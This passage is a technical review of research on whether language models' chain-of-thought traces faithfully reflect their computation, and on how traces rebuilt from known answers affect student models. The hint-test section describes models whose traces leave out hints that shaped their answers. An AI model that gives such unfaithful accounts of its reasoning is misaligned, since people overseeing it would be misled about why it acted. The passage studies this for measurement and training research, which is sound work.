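Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of papers on chain of thought explicitly treat it as a way to interpret models, and they advise against doing so without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from hint tests, which count an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, so any readable account has to leave some of it out.

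They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to these supposedly unfaithful traces. One replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. The other trained the model to unlearn individual steps and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces that could be tested this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse pattern, with more traces passing the ellipsis test and fewer passing the unlearning test.

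The tests give conflicting results partly because they measure different things, so a trace can pass any one of them and fail the others. The hint test checks whether the trace reports a particular cause, the ellipsis test checks whether the model uses the text, and the unlearning test checks whether the model's weights contain what the steps express.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, which they see as evidence that the model had left the hint out for brevity. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentions the hint in just 13% of its traces, independently each time, the chance for 16 traces is

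1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%

A user who reads only one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra samples barely helped the small models when the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, which suggests that the type of hint affects whether a model can report it at all.

Their strongest argument comes from mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that goes through the trace and a part that bypasses it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 5% when it has the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping this trace raises the probability to 15%, so the direct effect is 10 points. Removing the hint again and substituting the trace that the model wrote under its influence gives 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. (The numbers are invented.)

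With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was usually the larger of the two for metadata tags, which state the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. Some of the indirect effect may come from traces that already state the hinted answer, since Garcia found that small models tend to copy answers stated in the trace.

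Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can omit a hint and still help produce the answer. But a trace that passes on a hint's influence without naming it fails one of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set, that a trace must disclose every critical cause. Someone who reads it to find out why the model chose B will be misled, even if every sentence helped to produce B. Both sides want researchers to check traces with causal methods.

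### When does a model need to write the steps?

A model can do only limited computation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results to solve some problems. A model that remembers the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 can give its perimeter at once. It is much less likely to remember the right triangle with legs of 57 and 176, so it has to square both legs, add the squares to get 34,225, take the square root to get 185, and add the three sides to get 418. If it can't do all this internally, some of these numbers have to appear in the text, and an error in one of them will probably carry through to the answer.

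Written steps are therefore most informative about a model's computation when the model can't reach the answer without them. Comparing its accuracy with and without a trace gives a first indication of whether it needs the steps. If accuracy is the same, the trace may still describe factors that influenced the answer, but the model could have answered without writing them down.

Whether the steps are necessary also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran their MMLU test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The probe was accurate early in the trace for R1, but for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model trained on R1's outputs may therefore need steps that R1 could do without.

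Even if a model needs to write something, it may not need the content. Garcia cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens let a model do hidden computation. Removing a trace tests whether the model needs the text at all. To test whether the model uses the content, a researcher has to change the content and see whether the answer changes to match.

### A rebuilt trace cannot have caused its answer

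A forward trace comes before the answer and can help cause it. How much it contributes varies, but researchers can investigate this by changing a step in the trace and letting the model continue.

A rebuilt trace is written from an existing answer, so its steps can't have helped produce that answer. If a dataset already contains the answer "30 cm", a reconstruction model may write steps about Pythagoras and then repeat "30 cm" at the end. Only the repeated answer can depend on those steps. Corrupting the rebuilt trace and giving it to a model shows how that model uses the text, which may be useful to know before training on it, but it doesn't show how the original answer was produced.

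*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, relays an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that a causal path from question to trace to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. A trace written before the answer can cause that answer while omitting the hint that shaped it. An explanation written afterwards can be accurate, as when someone correctly remembers why they took a particular route to work. A reconstruction model has no memory of how the answer was reached, so confirming its account would take evidence from the original process, such as the original trace or access to the model that produced the answer.

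## How can one measure how much a trace leans on the answer?

A rebuilt trace can't have helped produce its answer, but the answer can shape the trace. Peng and colleagues call this influence "anchoring". They measure it by the words in the trace, by how much easier the trace is to predict when the answer is visible, and by how much easier the answer is to predict after the trace.

They applied the measures to 1,000 traces from each of four prompting methods. The questions came from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the answers came from their revision pipeline, which does not leave a reasoning trace. A scoring model read the finished traces and supplied the probabilities. Unless stated otherwise, it was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open model.

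### Three measures

Lexical anchoring is the overlap between the trace and the answer, ignoring words that already occur in the question:

lexical anchoring = overlap of R with (A minus the words in Q)

In the triangle problem, the answer is "30 cm" and the question contains "cm", so only "30" counts. This count detects copying but misses paraphrases such as "half of sixty". It also includes the "30" at the end of a genuine derivation.

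For trajectory anchoring, the scoring model predicts the next token of the trace twice, once from the question and the trace so far, and once with the answer as well. The measure is the average fall in entropy:

trajectory anchoring = average over positions t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

Suppose seeing the answer lowers the entropy from 1.5 to 0.9 bits at one position, from 0.4 to 0.3 at another and from 0.7 to 0.5 at a third. The gaps are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, so the score, which is their average, is 0.3. After "The three sides have to add up to", the gap would be large, because "30" is predictable only to a model that has seen the answer. After "25 + 144 =", it would be close to zero, because "169" is predictable either way. The measure directly targets the mismatch between training and inference, since the student will have to write each token without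 the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction. A token's surprisal is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Write ℓ for the average log-probability per token of the answer, which is its average surprisal with a minus sign. The measure is the share of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes:

probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

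If the trace raises ℓ from −2.0 to −0.8 bits per token, the score is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. If the trace makes the answer harder to predict, the score is set to zero.

A trace can score high on one of the last two measures and low on the other. In the forward derivation with Pythagoras' theorem, the question alone makes most steps easy to predict, so trajectory anchoring is low. But by the end of the derivation, the scoring model gives "30" a probability close to 1, so probabilistic anchoring is high.

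### Reference points and zones

The raw scores have different scales, so Peng and colleagues convert each to a scale from 0 to 100. Zero is the average for forward traces, 50 is the median of the four prompting methods, and 100 is twice as far from zero as the median. For trajectory anchoring (with raw scores multiplied by 100), forward traces average 2.3 and the median is 33.1, which puts the top of the scale at 63.9. A neutral prompt that simply asks for an explanation of the answer has a raw score of 31.5, which becomes

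100 × (31.5 − 2.3) / (63.9 − 2.3) ≈ 47.5

A score of 50 therefore means that a method is typical of those in this comparison, not that half of the trace depends on the answer. The raw scores are more informative here. Knowing the answer makes ordinary rebuilt traces much easier to predict, but hardly changes how predictable forward traces are.

Four reference conditions show how the measures behave at the extremes. These scores use Qwen3-8B as the scoring model:

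| Reference condition | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward traces | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traces with added probabilistic anchoring | 93.8 | 69.8 | 100.0 |
| Traces with added trajectory anchoring | 6.8 | 100.0 | 34.5 |
| The answer itself in place of a trace | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Forward traces score 15.4 on lexical anchoring because the averaging counts traces with less overlap than the forward average as zero and counts those with more overlap in full. Some of the overlap in any rebuilt trace would therefore be expected even without access to the answer.

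The third row shows that word overlap alone is not enough to measure how much a trace depends on the answer. Those traces contain fewer of the answer's words than forward traces do, yet knowing the answer makes them far easier to predict.

Peng and colleagues then sort individual traces into four zones by their trajectory and probabilistic scores:

| Zone | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring |
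|---|---|---|
| Reason | Low | Low |
| Encode | Low | High |
| Monitor | High | Low |
| Copy | High | High |

The scores only describe how predictable the text is, so the names are interpretations. "Monitor", for example, suggests a model that keeps checking the hidden answer without giving it away, which the scores don't measure. The reference traces with added probabilistic anchoring also score almost 70 on trajectory anchoring, so they aren't a clean example of the Encode zone.

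### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

One remedy is to forbid the model to use what it has seen. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model three times, with "DO NOT" in capitals, not to state or hint at the solution in its explanation. In a harsher version, they added a warning that a model leaking the solution will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". The table compares these prompts with the neutral one and with their own method, in which the model first writes an outline, or skeleton.

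| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Do not reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Forbidding the model to reveal the answer lowered lexical anchoring by less than 2 points and raised trajectory anchoring by 5. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, trajectory anchoring rose by only 1.2 points, from 49.6 to 50.8. These results suggest that the instruction didn't make the traces less dependent on the answer, but they are weaker evidence that it made them more dependent.

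The researchers have changed their account of this result. According to the abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026, suppression increases both probabilistic anchoring and an older measure, entropic anchoring. In the newer results, probabilistic anchoring falls slightly.

Entropic anchoring measured the shape of the entropy curve over a trace, on the theory that rationalisations explore too little and then return abruptly to the answer. It did not compare predictions with and without the answer, and it rose with trace length. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated it against forward traces, the supposed increase disappeared, and the suppression prompt scored 10.65 against 10.88 for the neutral one. They replaced it with trajectory anchoring. The description of their public code, *SSR*, still listed the old measure in July 2026.

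A proposed explanation for the rise in trajectory anchoring draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of thought suppression. Someone who tries not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for thoughts of the bear, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that has to avoid revealing an answer might likewise have to keep track of it.

Peng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and name tests that could refute it, but they haven't run them. If the hypothesis is right, a suppression prompt should make the model pay more attention to the answer as it writes, make the answer easier for a probe to find in the model's activations, and make changes to the activations related to the answer affect the trace more.

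A simpler possibility is that a model forbidden to use the answer's words paraphrases them. A paraphrase of the answer is hard to predict from the question alone and easier to predict when the answer is also given, so trajectory anchoring could rise without any monitoring. The zone results also provide little support for the monitoring hypothesis. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the suppression prompt raised the share of traces in the Monitor zone only from 26.3% to 26.6%.

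### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, which gives the model an outline to follow instead of the answer. The model sees the question and the answer and first writes a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (infer) or EVAL (evaluate), and a short description that should name the operation but not its result. The model then writes one paragraph for each step.

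A shortened skeleton for the triangle problem might be:

> 1. PLAN: Identify which lengths the perimeter needs.
> 2. RETR: Recall how the sides of a right triangle are related.
> 3. INFR: Calculate the missing side.
> 4. EVAL: Check that it is longer than either leg.
> 5. SUMM: Add the three sides.

This would work for any right triangle with two known legs, so it doesn't reveal the 30. "Calculate the missing side, 13" would break the rule.

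The idea is that a skeleton is too small to carry much of the answer. With eight possible tags, each tag can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the tags of an eight-step skeleton can convey at most 24 bits. If each description reveals at most ε bits more about the answer, the total for a skeleton of n steps is at most

3n + nε bits

Twenty-four bits is very little for an 800-bit answer (400 tokens with 2 bits of surprisal each), but it would be more than enough to encode the whole of a short answer such as "30". The limit also applies only to the skeleton. The model still sees the answer when it writes the paragraphs, so anything the skeleton leaves out can enter the trace then. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on measurements to show that the finished traces improve. They didn't report the stricter test of hiding the answer after the model has written the skeleton.

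The measurements do show an improvement. The skeleton method has the lowest score on all three measures, and it also moves more traces into the Reason zone, here with Qwen3-8B as the scoring model:

| Prompt | Reason | Encode | Monitor | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37.6% | 19.4% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| Do not reveal the answer | 38.9% | 16.1% | 26.6% | 18.4% |
| Do not reveal it, with threats | 38.8% | 18.7% | 26.8% | 15.7% |
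| Skeleton first | 50.6% | 12.7% | 25.3% | 11.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the Encode and Copy zones. About a quarter of the traces remain in the Monitor zone, and nearly half are still outside the Reason zone.

The skeleton removes only part of the measured dependence on the answer. With Qwen3-4B as the scoring model, it lowers trajectory anchoring from 31.5 to 22.8, while forward traces score 2.3. This removes about 30% of the excess over forward traces, compared with about 22% for probabilistic anchoring.

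A skeleton-based trace also starts to help predict the answer sooner. A quarter of the way through, it has made the answer easier to predict by 0.037 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for a neutral trace. By the end, the neutral trace has helped more, by 0.141 bits per token compared with 0.111. An early plan appears to set the answer's direction sooner, while the later text reveals less of its detail.

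A trace could score low simply because it is off topic. Peng and colleagues checked for this by having a language model judge whether each trace was heading toward the same kind of response as the answer. The skeleton traces passed 98.9% of the time and the neutral ones 99.6%. This rules out severe drift, but the test is lenient, because a trace fails only if it addresses a different request, takes an incompatible stance or is too vague to classify. Even traces altered much more aggressively by another method passed 92.6% of the time.

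A separate rating measures whether a trace stands on its own as a derivation. In the conversation about football fans, the neutral trace, which contains praise for its own agreement with the "provided response", scored 3.0 out of 5, the suppression trace 3.5 and the skeleton trace 5.0. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

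### Should a trace make its answer predictable?

A good derivation should make its answer easier to predict. After a complete solution to the triangle problem, a competent model will give "30" a probability close to 1. A vague trace such as "find the missing side and add everything up" would have lower probabilistic anchoring only because it omits the calculation.

In REER, a high score on almost the same quantity counts in a trace's favor. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal, so when ℓ rises from −2.0 to −0.8, perplexity falls from 4 to about 1.74. For a given question and answer, the trace with the lowest perplexity also has the highest probabilistic anchoring. Wang and colleagues would keep this trace as the best explanation of the answer, although Peng and colleagues would count its score as a sign of leakage.

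Several reinforcement learning methods also reward traces that make a known answer more probable. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and uses the probabilities of its tokens as the reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) makes the same substitution but uses the log-probability. *RLP* (2025) applies the idea to ordinary text by rewarding a thought for how much it raises the log-probability of the next token, compared with having no thought. This reward has the same form as the numerator of probabilistic anchoring.

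In RLPR and RLP, the model writes its reasoning before it sees the text that the reasoning should predict, so it can't copy that text. A high score has to come from useful reasoning or a lucky guess. When a trace is rebuilt from the answer, the same score could come from copying the answer.

One might therefore count as leakage only the amount by which a rebuilt trace predicts the answer better than a forward trace does. Peng and colleagues found that forward traces remove about 0.3% of the answer's surprisal on average, compared with 5.8% for neutral rebuilt traces and 4.6% for skeleton-based ones. But these forward traces didn't lead to the answers they are scored against. The model reasoned from the question alone, while the answers came from many rounds of revision, and a plan for one good reply to a chat message won't predict the wording of a different good reply. A fairer baseline would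 be how well a forward trace predicts the answer that the same model went on to write.

The figures are also low because chat answers are long and varied. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewards based on the answer's probability work well on tasks with checkable answers, but that on long-form answers, training with reasoning matched ordinary fine-tuning only by eliminating the trace. When many different answers are acceptable, even sensible reasoning may do little to predict the exact words of one of them.

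Another result from Peng and colleagues suggests that low probabilistic anchoring isn't always better. In one variant of the skeleton method, they asked for paragraphs that develop a specific criterion, doubt or piece of evidence. Trajectory anchoring fell from 33.3 to 27.8, and a few more traces passed the check for drift, but probabilistic anchoring rose from 40.8 to 44.1. More concrete reasoning apparently revealed more of the answer, even though the text depended less on access to the answer.

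### Rewarding one kind of dependence and penalising the other

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, combined the two directions in one reward. Their teacher model sees a question and its solution and writes an explanation. A student model then reads the explanation. In simplified form, the teacher's reward is

(log-probability of the solution, given the question and explanation) − λ × (difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions of the explanation)

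Unlike the student, the teacher has the solution when it makes its predictions. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. An explanation earns a high reward if it leads to the solution through steps the student could have expected from the question.

When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty for explanations that depart from what the student would write, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation. Students trained on these explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for the untrained model and 49.5% for students whose teacher was trained with the full reward. So making the solution predictable is a poor goal on its own, but it can work when combined with the penalty.

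The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Cetin and colleagues use as a penalty, also detects a kind of dependence that trajectory anchoring misses. Suppose a model without the answer gives "17" a probability of 0.9 as the next token and "30" a probability of 0.1, and that seeing the answer reverses these numbers. The more likely token changes, but the entropy is about 0.47 bits in both cases, so the entropy gap is zero. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, and here it is about 2.5 bits.

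Peng and colleagues also report the KL divergence, which supports their ranking. It is 0.96 for the neutral prompt, 1.00 for the suppression prompt and 0.65 for the skeleton method. But the two measures conflict for one of the other methods they tried. Its raw trajectory score is 1.8, slightly below that of forward traces, so by the entropy gap alone its traces would seem almost independent of the answer. Yet its KL divergence is 0.56, not far below the skeleton's.

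### What an average can hide

Access to a solution changes a model's predictions more at some tokens than at others. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) compares a model's predictions with and without a verified solution in view. In one programming example, the model's own attempt and the verified solution used different algorithms. Most predictions barely changed, and the large changes came mostly where the two algorithms diverged, such as in the choice of data structure. Throughout training, about a quarter of the tokens showed strong differences.

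A long trace can have a low average even if the answer determined its one important decision. Cetin and colleagues guard against this by penalising the largest difference as well as the average. Peng and colleagues save computation by measuring the entropy gap at only five positions, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through each trace. If a quarter of the tokens depend strongly on the answer and are scattered at random, the chance that all five positions miss them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Over 1,000 traces such errors largely average out, but they make the zone of any single trace uncertain.

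The effect of seeing the answer also depends on the kind of word. *Rebellious Student* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a correct solution and checked which words in its earlier attempts became more or less probable. Words that open a new line of thought, such as "wait", "another" and "consider", tended to become less probable, while words that close one, such as "conclude", "correct" and "final", became more probable. A visible answer thus discourages exploration, which fits the worry that rebuilt traces teach students to confirm an answer instead of searching for one.

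### Low anchoring is not faithfulness

Forward traces are at zero on the anchoring scale, so a low score means a rebuilt trace resembles a forward trace in the respects the scoring model can measure. A low score doesn't mean the trace reports how anyone reached the answer. When a reconstruction model writes a textbook derivation from "30 cm", the derivation can have a trajectory anchoring close to zero even though it leaves out that the model had the answer. Lower anchoring can make this omission harder to notice.

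The problem is clearest on easy questions. The probing experiments suggest that the reasoning there may be a post-hoc justification, but trajectory anchoring will still be low, because showing the scoring model an answer it can already produce changes little.

Genuine reasoning can also score high. Suppose a mathematician solves a problem with an unusual substitution and mentions it in the written solution. A scoring model will assign the substitution in the mathematician's notes a higher probability when it is given the solution than when it is given only the question. The notes would then look anchored at that point, although the mathematician wrote them before the solution.

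A researcher can test whether the answer influenced a trace by changing the answer and having the reconstruction model write the trace again. Peng and colleagues did this as a side test. On a scale based on word sequences, where a higher score means a larger change, the traces scored 0.812 with the neutral prompt and 0.799 with the skeleton method. On a comparison of content words, they scored 0.903 and 0.856. The skeleton traces therefore changed only slightly less than the others. But a model that samples its text will write a somewhat different trace even when the answer stays the same, and the paper doesn't report how different. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much of the change came from the new answer and how much was ordinary variation.

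## When does training on rebuilt traces help, and when does it harm?

Peng and colleagues expected the train-inference mismatch to do harm. They predicted that students would learn more from less anchored traces, with the largest difference on problems unlike those in the training data. They tested this by training students on traces from each of their prompts.

### Better replies, worse mathematics

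The training data came from 100,000 LMArena requests. Qwen3-Max wrote the answers, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large open model, used each prompt to write a trace for every answer. Every student trained on the same requests and answers, so only the traces differed.

Peng and colleagues also tested a distilled version of the skeleton method, because a prompted model sometimes omits the tags or puts results into the skeleton. They fine-tuned Qwen3-235B-Instruct on examples of skeletons with matching traces, then used it to generate the training data.

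The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. EQ-Bench 3 tests how a model handles emotional situations, and IFEval checks whether it follows instructions such as a word limit.

| Traces | Arena-Hard v2 | EQ-Bench 3 | IFEval | Multi-Challenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
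| Do not reveal the answer | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Do not reveal it, with threats | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton traces, which had the lowest anchoring scores, produced better students on every test than traces from the other prompts did. The distilled version did better still, and it also came first on the four chat tests for the other three students. Skeleton traces beat neutral ones on the chat tests, but the results don't include a score for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training on either improved Qwen3-8B.

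On the two tests that do include a score from before this training, every trained version of Qwen3-8B scored lower than the original model. The larger Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3 to 56.7 on AIME after training on neutral traces. The prompted skeleton didn't improve on that 56.7, and the distilled skeleton raised it only to 59.2. On GPQA-Diamond, the distilled skeleton raised Qwen3-32B's score from 64.1 to 65.2, but that is a difference of only about two of the 198 questions.

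### How much of the AIME loss comes from the visible answer?

Peng and colleagues attribute the drop on AIME to a "linear, confident, non-exploratory" style that student models pick up from traces written with the answer in view. They also note that the training data had no mathematics comparable to competition problems. Fine-tuning on 100,000 chat requests could weaken a model's mathematics whatever the style of the traces, especially if they are much shorter than the reasoning the model normally writes for competition problems.

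Replacing neutral traces with distilled skeleton ones restored 10.9 of the 36.7 points that Qwen3-8B had lost on AIME 2025, or about 30%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about three problems. The other 25.8 points could come from the traces' remaining dependence on the answer, the subject matter or the style of the model that wrote the traces. Peng and colleagues could have investigated this by training a student on forward traces for the same requests and testing it on AIME, but they report the comparison with forward traces only for Arena-Hard.

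For that comparison, they used 16,000 requests. Qwen3-Max-Preview reasoned from each request alone, either once or three times and then picking its best attempt. They then repeated the experiment with Kimi 2.5 as both teacher and judge.

| Training data | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One forward trace | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three forward traces | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Rebuilt, neutral prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
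| Rebuilt, skeleton first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Rebuilt, distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Plain reconstruction did worse than having a strong model answer each request once, even though the revised answers behind the rebuilt traces were presumably better than the answers from the forward traces. The prompted skeleton beat the best of three forward traces by 1.5 and 0.4 points, so only the distilled version has a clear lead.

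It isn't clear why the distilled version does so well. Peng and colleagues give two training objectives for its students, which are to predict the skeleton from the question and answer, and to predict the trace from the question, answer and skeleton. Both put the answer in the student's input, but a benchmark question comes without one. The formulas may describe the teacher instead, or the student may drop the answer at a later stage. The main text doesn't settle this. If the students did train with the answer in their input, their good scores would be evidence against the idea that this kind of mismatch between training and test inputs is harmful.

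The anchoring tables also cover only the prompted methods, so they can't show whether the best training traces were the least anchored. But two judge models rated the distilled traces as the least dependent on the answer. GPT-5.4, for example, scored their dependence at 3.04, compared with 4.48 for neutral traces.

### A visible solution can remove most of the reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) both trained and tested on mathematics, which avoided the problem of missing mathematics. They first looked at how showing a model the solution changes what it writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason on R1's outputs, and 100 problems that it solved only some of the time.

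The count covers ten words that tend to express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| What the model sees | Correct | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Question and final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Question and condensed solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
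| Question and full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution is an earlier correct response, including all the reasoning before the final write-up. The condensed solution is what the model wrote after seeing a full one. The model wrote a seventh as much text this way and used far fewer uncertainty words, even relative to length.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind, written either from the question alone or with the full solution in view.

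| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Forward traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Traces written with the full solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the second set cut the model's score by more than half on AIME and by over a quarter on the much easier MATH500. Every training example ended in the right answer, so wrong answers cannot explain the loss, and neither can a lack of mathematics. The second set's traces expressed less doubt than the first's, but they were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000. A student that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens will fail problems that need more work, whether or not it also learns to express less doubt.

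The experiment is also unlike most reconstruction, because a developer who has the full reasoning doesn't need to rebuild it. Developers usually start from a finished answer, which is closest to the write-up condition. In that condition, the model wrote almost as much as before and expressed almost as much doubt. It got 22% of the answers wrong even though its prompt contained a correct write-up, which suggests that it often worked through the problem again instead of copying.

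Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune a student on these write-up traces, so the fall from 54.79 to 20.21 is not an estimate of what reconstruction from answers would do. They also told the model to solve the problem. Most reconstruction prompts are instead requests for the thinking behind a given answer, which might lead to more confident text.

Peng and colleagues' forward traces were also an easy case, because the student had written them itself. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct forward traces from a larger model, and its average on three competition tests fell by 5.65 points. Training it on its own correct traces raised the average by 0.93 points. So a student can get worse by imitating another model's reasoning even when that model never saw the answer. This could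 explain some of the loss in Peng and colleagues' students.

### Training on the student's own text

Kim and colleagues could test the write-up condition in a second kind of training, called on-policy self-distillation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes the basic method:

1. The student writes a response from the question alone.
2. A second copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the question, a correct solution and the student's response. It writes nothing itself, but computes its own probabilities for each next token of the response.
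3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose a student model working on the triangle problem has written "25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is". The student might give "13" a probability of 0.7, while a teacher model given the solution gives it 0.98. Training the student to match the teacher helps here. But after writing "13", the student might start the next sentence with "Wait" 10% of the time, to check the calculation. Because the teacher has the solution, it might give "Wait" a probability of 0.01, so training also makes the student check less often.

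This method produces no rebuilt traces, but its training signal also comes from a model that can see the answer. The student practises on its own text, which removes one possible cause of harm. Kim and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed more than average on all the uncertainty words: 1.9 times the average for the most common form of "Wait" and up to 6.8 times for "Hmm".

When the full solution was in view, this training lowered AIME 2024 scores from their starting values by about 41% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. GRPO, which rewards correct final answers without showing the model a solution, raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7 to 56.0.

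When the teacher saw only the final write-up, the students' scores fell less but still ended below where they started. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 kept falling as training went on. So showing the teacher a write-up can harm the student, even though the resulting traces look almost normal. Trace length and word counts apparently don't capture everything that changes.

One example shows that a student can lose the habit of rechecking its work. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The model trained with visible solutions found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. It did not apply the second condition when counting, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The model trained with GRPO kept rechecking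 its conditions and reached the correct answer of 45.

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports a more obvious sign of the mismatch. After training with a teacher that could see solutions, students sometimes referred to "the given solution" when tested with only the question.

A student may learn nothing from a teacher that solves every problem. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a toy task in which a response is a row of zeros and ones and is correct if all its digits are equal. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given a hidden digit and always recommends it, so it always succeeds. But the student can't see the hidden digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far. Averaged over many examples, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, which matches how the student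 already picks.

The toy result holds only if the student writes the text. If the student instead trained on rows the teacher had written, such as 0000000000 and 1111111111, it would learn to repeat the first digit and would always succeed. In this case the student can learn something from a written trace that it can't learn from the teacher's corrections, because the trace contains a pattern the student can follow without the hidden information.

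### Is the missing doubt the cause?

To test whether losing uncertainty words is enough to cause harm, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO again but penalized the ten words, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation.

This is good evidence that suppressing such words contributes to the loss, but the words may matter less than the checking that follows them. A model that can't write "wait" or "check" also does less checking, so the intervention can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of checking.

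Kim and colleagues told the model to solve each problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, with the full solution still in view, but self-distillation with this prompt still caused a large loss. The model wrote 3,098 tokens and 31.4 uncertainty words, up from 1,873 and 8.8 but far below the 13,054 and 182.5 it wrote from the question alone. The trained students' predictions also became more certain, and the average entropy of the DeepSeek model's predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248. So adding phrases such as "hmm" to rebuilt traces, as the REER prompt does, may not restore what a visible solution removes.

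### How hard the training pushes

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) found that a full solution can help if the training gives less weight to advice the student has no basis for. With standard self-distillation on competition problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 61.4% to 84.1% on held-out problems from the same collection, but fell from 51.9% to 43.8% on average across other mathematics benchmarks (AIME, AMC and MATH-500). These scores are averages over ten runs, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

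The usual training objective, forward KL divergence, weights each token by the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a token 0.9, its weight is 0.9 whether the student's own probability is 0.4 or 0.001. Jukić and Titov used the squared Hellinger distance, which weights each token in proportion to the geometric mean of the two probabilities:

√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6  and  √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03

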